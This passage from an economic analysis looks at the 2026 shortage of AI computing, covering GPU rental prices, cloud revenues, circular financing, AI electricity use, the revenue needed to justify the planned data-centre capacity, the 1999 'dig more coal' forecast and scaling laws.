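The first quarter is harder to explain. SemiAnalysis says one-year contract prices were rising fast in January and February, and that on-demand chips of every kind had sold out by March. Those reports are difficult to reconcile with a spot price 23% below January's. A firm planning a year ahead might well pay more for certainty while spot hours were cheap, but spot hours shouldn't be cheap when on-demand chips are sold out. Perhaps the market turned in early March, when the B200's price began to climb, and SemiAnalysis noticed the change first in contracts because they account for most of the spending.

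By September the shortage was severe. In *ClusterMAX 3.0*, SemiAnalysis's ranking of cloud companies that rent out chips, Nanos, Harshe and Kruse (2026) wrote that "GPU supply has gone to zero."

Then some rents fell. SemiAnalysis recorded a 10% drop in November in contract rents for the B300 and GB300, among Nvidia's newest chips, according to Trading Center's *Nvidia, noleggi GPU in calo del 10% secondo SemiAnalysis*. Sen reports in *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates* that SpaceX, which rents out chips on a large scale, cut its price for small clusters of Blackwell chips (the B200's generation) from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12. Waters (2026) reports in *The Pump Before the Dump*, a bearish newsletter, that Ornn's H100 index fell 4.2% in a month to $3.19. Waters thinks every glut begins this way, with sellers keeping their posted prices while quietly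 giving discounts.

That may be right, but the November figures don't establish it. SpaceX's reduced price was still above the $8.77 that Ornn had recorded for a B200 in October, so SpaceX had been charging well above the market price and had only partly closed the gap. The H100, at $3.19, still rented for nearly 30% more than in January. Rents had also fallen much further in the first quarter, and then doubled for some chips. Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, says prices are falling only for clusters under about 5,000 chips and rising a lot for larger ones with fast networks between the chips. He is selling the larger ones, so his claim is weak evidence by itself, but the two markets do differ, because a big training run can't use fifty small clusters in fifty places. In July, RenewEconomy's *Spitting chips* predicted that supply would catch up with demand around 2028. If supply began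 to catch up in November, that forecast was a year or more too late.

### Sales and order books

Microsoft's Azure cloud business took in $33.2 billion in the September quarter of 2026, up 48% on a year earlier. The Straits Times' *Microsoft beats expectations fuelled by Azure cloud business* (2026) reported that Google's cloud division doubled its revenue to $30.7 billion. Together they sold about $26 billion more than a year earlier. These figures include ordinary cloud services as well as AI.

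The timing of Azure's growth is stronger evidence of a shortage than its size, because opening data centres speeds up growth only if a company is short of space. Azure's growth rose from 42% to 48% in one quarter, according to Freedom Bunker's *MSFT Rises On Azure Beat… But Bookings Shrink And Backlog Stalls* (2026), and Microsoft had opened 31 data centres in the quarter before and 24 in that one. The analyst Dan Ives wrote in a note to clients, "The capacity landed and demand filled it." Microsoft expects 49–50% growth in the next quarter, according to Martin's *Microsoft’s profit jumps 32% despite big increase in spending* (2026).

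Microsoft's commercial backlog, the work that customers have signed for but Microsoft hasn't yet delivered, stood at $677 billion. That is 73% more than a year earlier and worth more than two and a half years of its current cloud sales. But the backlog was $678 billion in June, and new bookings fell 12%. Freedom Bunker interprets this as Microsoft using up old orders faster than it wins new ones. Bookings would also fall if Microsoft had already sold all its capacity for the next year, so the drop alone doesn't show whether demand still exceeds supply. If the backlog stayed flat for another quarter or two while Microsoft had capacity to sell, that would be stronger evidence of weakening demand.

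Anthropic has grown fastest of the AI companies. SemiAnalysis put its annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) at $9 billion at the end of 2025 and over $30 billion about a quarter later. In July the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel guessed in *Why compute might get 10x more expensive in coming years* (Dwarkesh, 2026) that it would end 2026 at $100–150 billion. Anthropic has since filed to list its shares. *The AI Boom Is Impressive. Can It Last?* (Lorica, 2026) lists improving economics, growing commitments to buy computing and a heavy dependence on coding among the filing's disclosures. Much of the growth would disappear if programmers stopped paying.

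OpenAI's position is less clear. Microsoft received $10 billion in the September quarter under its agreement to share OpenAI's revenue, according to The Daily Upside's *Microsoft Remains the Adult in the AI Room*. Microsoft's share is reportedly 20%, but dividing the payment by that share is a bad way to estimate OpenAI's sales, because the companies changed the deal in April and the payment may not match a single quarter's revenue. The size of the payment does show that OpenAI's customers spend a great deal. But by 12 November OpenAI had raised only about half of the $30 billion it wanted from investors, Waters reports.

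Dwarkesh points out that Anthropic's revenue has been growing tenfold a year, while the computing that AI companies own or rent grows about threefold. Each unit of computing must therefore bring in about 3.3 times as much revenue as the year before. That can happen through higher margins, more expensive computing, or using a larger share of chips to serve customers, and Dwarkesh thinks all three have been happening.

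### What a busy chip could do instead

An idle chip costs almost nothing to lend, but a busy one has an opportunity cost, since it has to stop doing something else.

Suppose an AI company owns a B200 chip that it could rent out for $8.77 an hour. The chip would bring in $30 an hour running a coding service or $2 an hour in advertising running free chat, and using it for a research experiment is worth $12 an hour to the company. The company should rent the chip out rather than use it for free chat. If it keeps offering free chat, either it values those users at $6.77 an hour or more on top of the advertising, perhaps because some will subscribe later, or it has made a mistake. These numbers are invented, but outsiders can apply the same reasoning to real decisions.

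SpaceX makes its own chatbot, Grok, but also rents chips to Grok's competitors. Google pays it around $900 million a month for 110,000 chips, or about $11 per chip per hour, roughly twice the spot price by Dwarkesh's estimate. Anthropic has committed up to $120.5 billion to SpaceX through 2029. Musk has reportedly told engineers to put revenue per chip ahead of AI benchmark scores. So SpaceX behaves as if another hour of work on Grok on one chip is worth less than about $11, at least for the chips that Google rents.

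Tunguz's *How Large is the AI Circle?* compares four figures for what a chip can earn in an hour. The Chinese company DeepSeek calculated a theoretical maximum of $38 for a chip running its models. The spot rent for a B200 chip was $8.77. SpaceX's contracts implied $5.27, but its third-quarter revenue came to only $2.44 per chip-hour, perhaps because it had yet to deliver much of the capacity it had sold. If companies could reliably rent a chip for $8.77 and earn $38 with it, they would keep renting more until the gap closed. The rent is therefore a better guide than DeepSeek's figure to the value of an additional chip, because the rent depends on the least valuable job that still gets a chip.

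AI companies face the same choice between customers and research. Dwarkesh cites an estimate that OpenAI spent about a quarter of its 2024 computing budget on inference, and thinks the share is now about half or more. If its total computing tripled each year for two years, computing for customers would have grown eighteenfold, and computing for everything else, mainly training and experiments, sixfold. Research would have grown ninefold if its share had held, so serving customers left it with a third less computing. Companies dislike giving up research computing because they expect today's models to look terrible within a year and want the chips to build the next ones. They still use about half their computing for research, which suggests that an extra chip is worth roughly as much to them there as in serving customers.

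Clouds that rent out chips also ration them, starting with small customers. SemiAnalysis reports that some of the biggest clouds have stopped renting out single machines. When it tried to find 64 older chips, half of the providers it asked had none, and some asked for longer contracts and more money up front. Clouds favor large customers because renting 10,000 chips to one customer is less trouble than renting them to a thousand. Small renters aren't necessarily doing less useful work, since some people were paying $14 an hour for short-term B200s at Amazon. The Azure customers to whom Microsoft gave lower priority than Copilot may also have had better uses for the chips than some Copilot users did.

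Rationing is hardest to see in chatbot subscriptions. A subscriber pays a fixed fee for an allowance of use and the posted price per token beyond it. Within the allowance, each extra request takes chip time but brings in no revenue. These extra requests are the least valuable ones a provider still serves, and it can eliminate them by shrinking the allowance without changing the subscription's advertised price. Ornn argues that the posted per-token price is therefore the true price of additional use. Outsiders can learn rather little from the rest of the subscription market about what users would pay.

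The investment bank UBS found that 60% of enterprises were cutting their AI spending because it had risen so much, according to *Where Will AI Stocks Go from Here?* (Pueyo, 2026). They included Uber and Walmart, as well as Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, which sell or build AI themselves. High prices are expected to make buyers drop their least useful work, which can end a shortage without new capacity. Pueyo takes the cuts as a sign that demand was weakening, but if they had been larger than the new demand, sales and rents would have fallen in the following months. Instead, Azure's growth sped up, and H200 rents were rising in October.

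In November, by contrast, Anthropic reportedly declined to renew a lease on about 50,000 of SpaceX's H200s. SpaceX offered them to others at about $5 an hour each, 23% below Ornn's price for actual deals. Anthropic presumably had a better use for the money, such as renting newer chips. Musk said at about the same time that Anthropic might want another 10 GW. If both are true, Anthropic has enough older chips but needs more newer ones.

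### Why the figures might overstate demand

Nearly everyone who describes the shortage profits from it. SemiAnalysis helps AI companies find chips to rent. Andreessen Horowitz led a $33 million investment in Ornn, according to a16z crypto's *Investing in Ornn*, and then published Ornn's rising prices. Musk told investors on 20 October that customers had "hounded relentlessly" for more of SpaceX's computing, and five weeks later SpaceX cut its prices. Mark Zuckerberg said in October that an H100 was worth more than a year earlier and that computing was still scarce, as Feeley (2026) reported in *Millions Watched Zuckerberg Sip A Guinness. Nobody Heard What He Said Next*. His company, Meta, is mostly a user of chips, but its profits look better when chips last longer. In 2025 it raised the assumed life of its servers to 5.5 years, which added $2.59 billion to that year's net income.

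The prices buyers pay are better evidence of demand than what sellers say. a16z crypto says that Ornn builds its index from completed trades instead of advertised prices, and a separate measure of completed rentals in EconoTimes was also rising in October. Google has no reason to pay double the spot price just to make computing look scarce. Skeptics use the same data, since Waters cites Ornn's index for the November fall. Because the index records falls as well as rises, it is more credible than a chief executive's claims on a podcast.

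A signed contract can also be cancelled, or the computing it covers can go unused. Musk says that either side can end SpaceX's agreements with Anthropic. The chip-renting company Lambda has an agreement with Nvidia worth about $34.9 billion, which it now describes as "currently terminable by either party". High occupancy doesn't necessarily mean that chips are in use, because Ornn counts a chip as occupied when somebody has rented it, even if it is idle. SemiAnalysis has heard of renters dividing up their clusters and subletting them, which suggests that some took more than they needed, but also that others were waiting to rent the surplus.

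Tokens are a closer measure of actual use. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many different models, was handling 125 times as many tokens as in January 2025, according to Galaxy's *Inference Market (and Micro) Structure*. But OpenRouter is a small and unusual part of the market, and its growth partly reflects customers switching, since open models have gone from 27% of its tokens to 75%. RenewEconomy, which also used figures from Google and Microsoft, estimated that token demand was growing six to ten times a year. So the use is real, but token counts exaggerate how much useful work gets done. An AI agent can use more computing on one request than hundreds of chatbot questions took in 2023, and some of that computing goes to making and fixing mistakes.

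Investors object most often to circular financing. Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in an AI start-up, which spends all of it on that company's cloud. The cloud company reports $10 billion of sales and its chips are busy, but the money was its own. If the start-up's own customers paid it $4 billion, outside demand is $4 billion, and the other $6 billion lasts only as long as the cloud company keeps funding the start-up. Cahn (2026, *Hope Amidst the AI Carnage*), who invests in young AI companies, thinks circular financing is so widespread that spending on data centres has become unsustainable, though he also thinks AI is improving faster than ever. Nvidia supports some of the clouds that buy its chips, but it cut its commitments to them from $36 billion to $32 billion in the third quarter. These commitments take effect only once a cloud has found financing and the computing is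 running.

The 2026 shortage is real even where circular money pays to rent the chips, but that funding makes it more fragile. How fragile depends on how much of an AI company's computing bill its customers cover. Anthropic's payments to SpaceX should reach $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year, which is between a quarter and three-eighths of the revenue Dwarkesh expected. Anthropic has other computing bills too, but its customers could plausibly pay for most of the total. OpenAI, whose fundraising is half finished, looks more dependent on investors, and Microsoft's backlog depends on OpenAI more than on any other customer.

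The last objection is that AI companies give a lot of computing away. Most American AI users are on free chatbots, and many would leave if they had to pay. But free users may account for only a small share of computing. Suppose ninety free users each ask ten questions a day, and ten paying users each give an agent five tasks a day, each taking as much computing as 300 questions. The free users would make up 90% of the people but use about 6% of the computing. The real split is unknown, and video and image generation, which SemiAnalysis names as a major source of new demand early in the year, could raise the free share considerably.

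Paid use could also be underpriced. SemiAnalysis argues that from 2023 to 2025 the makers of chips and other infrastructure captured all the value in AI, while the model companies earned little. By mid-2026 the model companies were earning high margins on running their models. Those margins exclude training costs, so they show only that customers pay more than it costs to serve them.

Ornn's comparison with open models is the better evidence here. At several levels of ability, though not all, an open model completed a task for about a fifth of what a comparable closed model cost at posted prices. Customers who pay five times as much as they need to are not buying because of a subsidy. Subscribers with generous allowances might be, and a provider short of chips can test this by reducing the allowances.

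## How much must demand grow to pay for the capacity being planned?

Demand for AI computing exceeded supply in 2026, but most of the capacity companies are planning won't open for years. In a June 2026 post, the economist John Q tried to estimate how much customers would have to buy by then to pay for it, starting from OpenAI's 2025 accounts.

1. OpenAI spent about $8 billion on running its models for customers, which accountants call the cost of revenue.
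2. If a quarter of that went on electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, OpenAI used (0.25 × $8bn) ÷ $0.10 = 20 TWh, or about 0.5% of US demand.
3. Doubling this to cover the other American AI companies gives 1%.
4. Official forecasts have demand growing 15% a year, which would take the share to about 2% by 2030. Four or five large power stations could supply the increase.
5. Share prices imply far more. A company worth $1 trillion, at 30 times its yearly profit, needs to make about $30 billion. If it keeps 30 cents of every dollar, it needs $100 billion of revenue and has $70 billion of costs, about ten times OpenAI's. Adding Anthropic and the AI part of the value of Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX makes it more like fifty times.
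6. Fifty times 1% is half of US electricity demand. Nobody could supply that much, and customers would never pay for it, so the boom will fade.

### The electricity in OpenAI's bill

Zitron reports in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* that OpenAI's cost of revenue was $7.5 billion, based on documents that the Financial Times verified.

John Q's guess that electricity is 25% of the cost is high. In Epoch AI's cost breakdown, electricity is 7% of the total, at a price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour. On those figures, $7.5 billion of spending on computing would cover 6.3 TWh of electricity, less than a third of his 20 TWh. Even 6.3 TWh may be too high, because OpenAI rents its computing and part of the rent is the provider's profit.

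He also deliberately leaves out training. When a reader asked about it, he replied that the training budget pays for "hyperscaling", the expansion he expects to fail. But training used electricity in 2025 whether or not it was a good idea. OpenAI paid Microsoft $17.2 billion, including $10.59 billion recorded as research and development, which Zitron thinks was mostly for training. If 7% of the total went to electricity, it paid for 14 TWh. If OpenAI instead paid the rate SemiAnalysis reports, about $14 billion a year per gigawatt, it had about 1.2 GW on average and used a little under 9 TWh.

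John Q made two mistakes that partly cancel out. OpenAI probably used 9 to 14 TWh at Microsoft's sites, plus whatever it used in capacity rented elsewhere. His figure was 20 TWh.

Counting chips gives a better estimate for the whole industry than doubling one company's bill. The world's AI chips would have needed about 30 GW at the end of 2025, twice as much as a year earlier, so the average requirement over 2025 was about 22 GW. The United States used 44% of the world's data centre electricity in 2024, according to the IEA. If its share of AI electricity was the same, American AI used 48 to 67 TWh in 2025.

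Amory Lovins, an energy analyst who has campaigned for decades for efficiency and renewables, provides a second check in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (Lovins, 2025). He estimates that AI uses about a quarter of data centres' electricity, which comes to 46 TWh in the United States in 2024.

| American AI's electricity use | TWh a year | Share of US demand |
|---|---|---|
| John Q, 2025 | 40 | 1% |
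| Lovins's quarter, 2024 | 46 | 1.1% |
| Chip count, 2025 | 48–67 | 1.2–1.7% |
| Chip count, rate at the end of 2026 | 130–185 | 3–5% |

John Q's 1% was therefore about right for 2025, but his forecast of 2% by 2030 was probably out of date within months. The figure in the last row is somewhat high because it assumes that the doubling continued through 2026 and counts chips that companies had bought but not installed. Halving it to allow for that still gives about 2%.

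### Where the fifty comes from

John Q's factor of fifty is a multiple of OpenAI's costs, because $70 billion is roughly ten times $8 billion and he then allows for about five trillion dollars of company value. He should have applied it to OpenAI's 0.5% of US electricity demand, but he applied it to the 1% that already includes the rest of the industry. Correcting this cuts his answer from half of US electricity demand to a quarter.

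The tenfold increase is wrong too. A price-earnings ratio applies to profit after all costs, so the $70 billion has to cover research, training, salaries and marketing as well as serving customers, but John Q compares it with the cost of serving customers alone. OpenAI's total costs in 2025 were $34 billion, so they would have to double.

Suppose five trillion-dollar AI companies each spend $70 billion a year, or $350 billion in total, all of it on data centres. If 7% of that goes on electricity, they spend $24.5 billion on it and use about 290 TWh. That is 7% of US demand and enough to run about 41 GW of IT capacity. Actual use would be lower, since some of the $350 billion is wages. One reader of the post pointed out that xAI and Anthropic, in their share prospectuses, assume long-term margins nearer 50% than the 30% used here. At 50%, the same profits need only $150 billion of costs, and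 electricity use falls to about 3% of US demand.

Supplying 7% more electricity would be hard, as the queues for grid connections show, but far from "utterly impossible". Those share prices could still prove too high, because the five companies would need combined revenue of $500 billion a year to justify them.

### One economist's habits and everyone else's

John Q argues that customers won't spend that much, starting with consumers. He notes that OpenAI already has 900 million weekly users. He pays $20 a month himself but says he would switch to a rival if the price doubled. If every company charged $100, he would buy a powerful computer and run an open model at home. Most people he knows use the free version, and he thinks they are unlikely to pay.

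Consumer subscription figures support his view. About 50 million of OpenAI's 900 million users subscribe to a paid plan, according to TechSpot. At $20 a month, they would bring in $12 billion a year. OpenAI would need more than 400 million subscribers at that price to bring in $100 billion a year from subscriptions alone.

John Q's argument about businesses has held up poorly. He thought that "tokenmaxxing", a fashion for companies to encourage staff to use as many tokens as possible, had briefly made huge growth look plausible and then collapsed. He also thinks AI agents are a poor bet because nobody checks their work along the way, so errors build up. Another reader objected at the time that Anthropic's revenue was still climbing after companies had dropped the fashion. In July, Cahn's *AI's $1.5T Question* (2026) gave a rumoured figure of $60 billion a year for that revenue and credited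 much of it to AI coding. If Dwarkesh Patel's guess for the end of 2026 is right, one company will reach the $100 billion that John Q's calculation requires, mostly from the agents he doubted.

His threat to run a model at home is more serious, because businesses can do the same. A third reader said their son, who writes software, uses open models for everything except the hardest tasks. Open models already do many tasks for about a fifth of the price. If most business customers switched to them, the chips would stay in use but AI companies would earn much less per gigawatt.

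Obsolete's *Ed Zitron Just Disproved the Core Claim Behind His AI Bubble Case* calculates from the same accounts that, by the end of 2025, OpenAI kept 43 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers, up from 28 cents a year earlier. That excludes training, on which the company lost far more than it made.

### What one gigawatt has to earn

Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, a draft for the Brookings Institution, estimates that a one-gigawatt AI campus in the United States costs about $41 billion. Two thirds of that is computing equipment, and the rest is the building and its power supply. Bain, a consulting firm, puts Meta's 600 MW Prometheus site at about $24 billion, or a similar $40 billion per gigawatt, according to ITPro's *Here's how AI could pay for itself*.

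Suppose investors want a 10% return, the chips last six years and the building lasts twenty. Each $100 spent on chips then has to bring in $23 a year, and each $100 spent on the building has to bring in $11.70 a year.

- Computing equipment: $27.3bn × 0.23 = $6.3bn a year
- Building and power supply: $13.7bn × 0.117 = $1.6bn a year
- Electricity, upkeep and other running costs: $1.5bn a year

A landlord needs to charge a total of $9.4 billion for a gigawatt, and Microsoft's $14 billion from OpenAI is well above that.

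But the AI company renting the site also has to pay researchers, salespeople and other staff, and its customers ultimately have to cover those costs as well as the rent. Van Nieuwerburgh allows for this by assuming that half of revenue is left after operating costs. In his updated model, described in EconoTimes' *Model Puts Mature Revenue Need at $3.55 Trillion for U.S. AI Capacity*, 188 GW of new American capacity is running by 2032. That capacity would need $3.55 trillion in revenue a year once it is all operating normally.

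| Assumptions (10% return throughout) | Revenue needed a year | Per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|
| Half of revenue left, chips last six years | $3.55tn | $18.9bn |
| A third of revenue left, chips last six years | $5.38tn | $28.6bn |
| Half of revenue left, chips last three years | $5.70tn | $30.3bn |

AI After Hours estimated revenue per gigawatt at about $21 billion for Anthropic and $13 billion for OpenAI. If those estimates are roughly right, Anthropic passes only the first of the three tests and OpenAI passes none.

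The life of a chip matters as much as the margin. In 2025 Dwarkesh Patel and a researcher at the AI Futures Project assumed in *Thoughts on the AI buildout* that chips are worthless after three years. So far that looks too pessimistic, since 90% of the six-year-old A100s on Ornn's books were rented out in September 2026. But that was during a shortage, and Van Nieuwerburgh objects that a shortage "cannot establish what pricing will look like after today's construction pipeline opens".

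A power shortage could also raise the revenue each gigawatt has to earn, because owners would replace chips sooner. Owners keep old chips running when they can't get better ones, but when power is scarce, it is more profitable to scrap an old chip early and use its electricity to run a more efficient one. Lovins reports that Nvidia's chief executive has suggested doing this with chips less than two years old. Nvidia sells the replacements, but the reasoning is sound.

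### The bill for everything on the drawing board

Estimates of the revenue AI needs have risen about as fast as the spending. In November 2025 the bank JPMorgan calculated that AI investment through 2030 would need about $650 billion a year in revenue, indefinitely, to return 10%. The bank equated this to $35 a month from every iPhone user, according to Tom's Hardware. Less than a year later, Bain estimated that AI would need to earn $6 trillion a year by 2031, as Rai reports in *Global AI industry needs to earn $6 trillion to justify data centres*.

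| Who | What the revenue has to pay for | Revenue needed |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan, November 2025 | Its model of AI investment through 2030 | $0.65tn a year |
| Cahn, July 2026 | One year of data centre spending | $1.5tn over the equipment's life |
| Van Nieuwerburgh, October 2026 | 188 GW in the US by 2032 | $3.55tn a year |
| Bain, September 2026 | The world's AI spending in 2031 | $6tn a year |

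Cahn doubles the about $750 billion that the largest cloud companies will spend in 2026, to leave a 50% margin, and gets $1.5 trillion in required revenue. His equivalent figure in September 2023 was $200 billion. Over a six-year chip life, $1.5 trillion is $250 billion a year for the sites built with one year's spending.

Bain's method is the weakest. Bain observes that cloud companies usually spend about a quarter of the industry's revenue on new capacity, expects spending of $1.5 trillion in 2031, and multiplies that by four to get the revenue needed. By the same rule, the $780 billion that Bain expects the five biggest builders to spend in 2026 would require $3.1 trillion of revenue. The industry doesn't have that much, yet those companies are still building. The rule fits a mature industry. If AI were still growing fast in 2031, less revenue would be enough for a while, and if growth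 had stopped, companies wouldn't be spending $1.5 trillion.

Current revenue is far below any of these annual totals. Patel's guess for Anthropic plus the nearly $2 billion a month that OpenAI was earning at the end of 2025 gives $125 billion to $175 billion a year. That leaves out smaller AI companies, any growth at OpenAI since then, and whatever Google and Meta earn by using AI to sell advertising. To reach $3.55 trillion in six years, revenue would have to grow 20 to 28 times over, or 65% to 75% every year.

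Anthropic has been growing much faster than that, so the rate doesn't sound outlandish, but the amounts do. In the sixth year alone, customers would have to increase their spending by about $1.5 trillion, more than three times what Google and Meta together earned from advertising in 2025.

Patel and his co-author calculated that if all 27 million of the world's software engineers used AI agents costing $1,000 a month each, they would cost $324 billion a year. Van Nieuwerburgh's total would require eleven professions of that size spending at the same rate. Patel and his co-author thought $400 billion a year was plausible by 2030, and noted that white-collar wages total tens of trillions of dollars a year. Bain sees $1.2 trillion to $1.8 trillion coming from existing kinds of consumer and business services. For the rest, it lists new forms of advertising, self-driving vehicles, robots and $2.7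 trillion of products nobody has developed yet.

Bain also says that paying for all this would require AI to add about 1% to the world's annual economic growth. John Q, a sceptic, estimated in a reply to a reader that AI will raise productivity growth by about 1% a year. So they roughly agree on how useful AI will be, but differ on how much of the benefit AI companies can charge for. If open models and competition push prices down, most of the benefit will go to users, as much of the internet's value did. These sums leave out price elasticity, meaning how quickly prices fall as capacity grows and how much more people buy when they do. They also assume that each new gigawatt earns as much as the last.

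### Forecasts that see no glut, and requests that aren't real

McKinsey's *Powering AI* concludes that building too many data centres is unlikely. It projects that the IT capacity American data centres need will grow 27% a year to reach 121 GW by 2030. It projects slower growth after that, roughly 16% a year, partly because demand for chips may become saturated and partly because owners will put more efficient chips into existing buildings.

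McKinsey bases its confidence up to 2030 on announced projects, places in the queue for grid connections and the spending plans of the biggest companies. These are good evidence of what builders intend, but weak evidence that customers will pay for the capacity. McKinsey's evidence about customers is mixed. About a third of the companies in its survey were using AI at scale and 39% could measure an effect on profits, while 71% reported negative outcomes from using it.

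Queues for grid connections are a poor guide to how much capacity will be built, because a developer can ask several utilities for power and build only where it gets an answer first. Australia is the best-documented case. By mid-2025 the national grid operator had received requests for 44 GW of data centres. At full capacity, these would have used nearly as much electricity as all the world's data centres. Oxford Economics' *Estimating Data Centre 'Phantom Demand'* (2025) describes how the firm and the grid companies cut the list down.

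The grid companies first set aside 14 GW of requests that lacked things like planning approval. The operator then applied its standard tests for large projects. Finally, the analysts removed duplicates. If three developers each applied for a connection to bid for the same customer's 200 MW project, the analysts counted it once. These steps ruled out six of every seven megawatts requested and left 7.9 GW of plausible projects, of which Oxford Economics thinks the country needs 6 GW. Data centres request more than their peak demand and rarely reach that peak, so the 6 GW would draw only about 2.8 GW on average.

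Amazon's cloud business paid for the briefing, and it has real projects that benefit when planners discount its rivals' speculative ones. But American evidence also suggests that many requests for power are speculative. McKinsey finds that requests from large users are nine times what it expects data centres to need by 2030, so about eight in nine of the requested megawatts would not be needed by then. When the utility AEP Ohio began demanding firmer financial commitments from large customers, its queue shrank from 30 GW to 5.64 GW. The asset manager Janus Henderson expects only about 85 GW of new data centre power this decade, roughly a tenth of the pipeline quoted in the press, and worries more about projects never being built than about a surplus.

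Phantom requests distort utilities' forecasts more than McKinsey's. McKinsey excludes most of the queue. Even the contracted and most likely projects add up to twice its forecast, which implies that some contracted projects won't be built. Utilities have to decide what to build for the requests they receive, and they tend to overestimate demand. Lovins cites a review by RMI, the energy research group he co-founded, which found that American utilities' forecasts made from 2012 to 2023 were 23% too high on average.

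Even without the phantom projects, the planned capacity is expensive. McKinsey's forecast implies adding 84 GW of IT capacity by 2030. At Van Nieuwerburgh's $18.9 billion per gigawatt, that would require about $1.6 trillion in revenue a year, roughly ten times what Anthropic and OpenAI earn now. Some of the 84 GW will serve ordinary cloud customers, so AI's share would be somewhat less, but AI revenue would still have to grow to several times its present level within four years.

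### "Dig more coal"

Americans have been warned before that computers would use a huge share of their electricity. In May 1999, *Forbes* published "Dig more coal—the PCs are coming" by Peter Huber and Mark Mills. *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins* (1999) reprints the article and Mills and Lovins's long argument about it. Huber and Mills wrote that somebody burned a lump of coal every time a customer ordered a book online. They estimated that the internet used 8% of US electricity and all digital equipment 13%, and thought it reasonable to expect the digital economy to use half the grid's electricity within a decade.

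Lovins describes a forecast that computing would use half of US electricity by 2020. American Scientist's *The Computer and the Dynamo* (2001) traced the numbers to their source and found another version of the forecast, 30 to 50% in two decades. Both were far too high. Data centres used about 2% of US electricity in 2010, according to slides from NASEO, the association of state energy officials, and 4.4% in 2023.

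The 1999 figures were wrong from the start. Mills assumed that a PC and its accessories used 1,000 watts, but researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory measured 150 to 200. Koomey (2000), in *Rebuttal to Testimony on ‘Kyoto and the Internet’*, got about 3% of US demand instead of Mills's 13%, even after counting everything, including the electricity used to make the machines. He also noted that electricity sales had grown 2.1% a year since the internet took off, down from 2.6% before. Mills had written the underlying report for the Greening Earth Society, which a group of coal companies and utilities had created.

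People believed him anyway. Lovins says they included US energy secretaries. Between 1997 and 2003, companies ordered more than 225 GW of new power plants because they expected demand that bore little relation to actual use. Demand took ten to twenty years to catch up. Telephone companies also overbuilt optical fibre after the press picked up a claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, which had been true only briefly in 1995–96. In 2002, 97% of the fibre was unused.

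Lovins thinks it is happening again. In May 2025 he warned of an "electricity bubble" that could waste hundreds of billions of dollars, mainly because computing is becoming more efficient. He estimates that the energy needed for a given AI task falls by about three quarters a year, while a gas plant takes 20 to 30 years to pay for itself. He also points out that from 2010 to 2018 the world's data centres did about six and a half times as much computing with only 6% more electricity. He recommends that regulators make developers guarantee their power payments, backed by bonds or insurance, so that the risk stays with the people who expect the profits.

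Parts of the parallel hold well. The requests are inflated, the people selling power plants benefit from alarming forecasts, and the plants will run for longer than anyone can predict demand. Mills (2025) is still making the argument, telling a House committee in April 2025 that wind and solar couldn't come close to meeting AI's needs.

But the measurements are much better than in 1999, when nobody had counted the machines properly and a PC's rated power could be several times what it really used. Analysts now have chip sales and satellite pictures to work from. They still start from rated power, but AI chips run at about 71% of capacity on average, so rated power overstates their use by a factor of about 1.4 instead of five. The growth also shows up in the records. Lovins wrote that the effect of AI on American electricity use had scarcely emerged from the noise, which was fair in early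 2025. Since then, electricity use at AI-focused data centres has grown by half in a year, and PJM has failed to buy enough capacity for 2027.

Efficiency may also help less than it did in the 2010s. Mytton's *AI data center energy in 2026* explains that the biggest saving that decade came from moving work out of companies' own inefficient computer rooms and into modern cloud sites. AI companies already use modern sites, so they can't make that saving again. AI chips have been getting more efficient for years, but their total electricity use has kept rising because people have used the savings to run bigger models and more of them.

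The old bubble also helps explain the present shortage. Makers of gas turbines expanded heavily for the boom of the early 2000s, and when orders collapsed, the unused factories nearly bankrupted some of them, according to Patel and his co-author. Today's makers have been slow to build factories that need decades of orders to pay off, which is one reason buyers can't get a large turbine before 2030.

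If data centre builders overestimate demand, the owners of the power plants will probably fare better than the owners of the chips. McKinsey expects 50 to 75 GW of old coal and gas plants to close by 2030, and the new plants could replace them. The gas plants of 2002 were eventually used, as was much of the fibre. But a chip bought in 2030 that sits unused for ten years will be worth almost nothing by then.

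## How fast does the value of extra compute fall?

An extra gigawatt is worth less than earlier ones because the most valuable work already has chips. Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate that a gigawatt must bring in $18.9 billion a year does not include this decline. The owner of one more gigawatt can use it to train a larger model, run more research experiments or serve more users, and the value of extra capacity falls at a different rate for each.

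### Training larger models

A language model learns by predicting the next token in a text. Researchers score its predictions with a number called the loss, which falls as the predictions get better. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI found that the loss falls smoothly as the computing used for training grows, a regularity now known as a scaling law. For training compute it was roughly:

loss ∝ compute^(−0.05)

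Doubling the compute multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.05), a fall of 3.4%. Each successive 10% cut in the loss takes about 8 times as much compute.

| Loss, compared with the first model | Compute needed | Added in this step |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | – |
| 90% | 8 | 7 |
| 81% | 68 | 59 |
| 73% | 556 | 488 |

Each equal improvement requires multiplying compute by the same factor. If the first model took 1 GW for three months, the last would take 556 GW for the same time, more than twice the total data-centre capacity the IEA expects in 2030.

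Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks these returns are extremely poor. In *The Scaling Paradox*, an essay on the website of the research group Forethought, he calculates that halving the loss takes about a million times the compute. GPT-3 used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3. Better training methods help. They have cut the compute needed for a given result by about two thirds a year, while companies have quadrupled the compute they use each year. The combined effect is like using 12 times as much compute each year, which lowers the loss by about 12% under the 2020 law. But Ord points out that better methods reduce the compute needed for every step by the same factor, so each step still takes 8 times as much compute as the last.

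Later measurements use a different formula. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (Hao and Merrill, 2026) collects estimates of how fast the loss falls as a model gets larger and as its training data grows. A training run's compute is proportional to the size of the model times the amount of data, and both have to grow together. If the loss falls with exponent α in model size and β in data, its exponent in compute is αβ/(α+β).

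| Estimate | Model size (α) | Data (β) | Compute | Compute needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.15 | 90 times |
| 2024 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 50 times |
| 2026, first family of models | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 430 times |
| 2026, second family | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 480 times |
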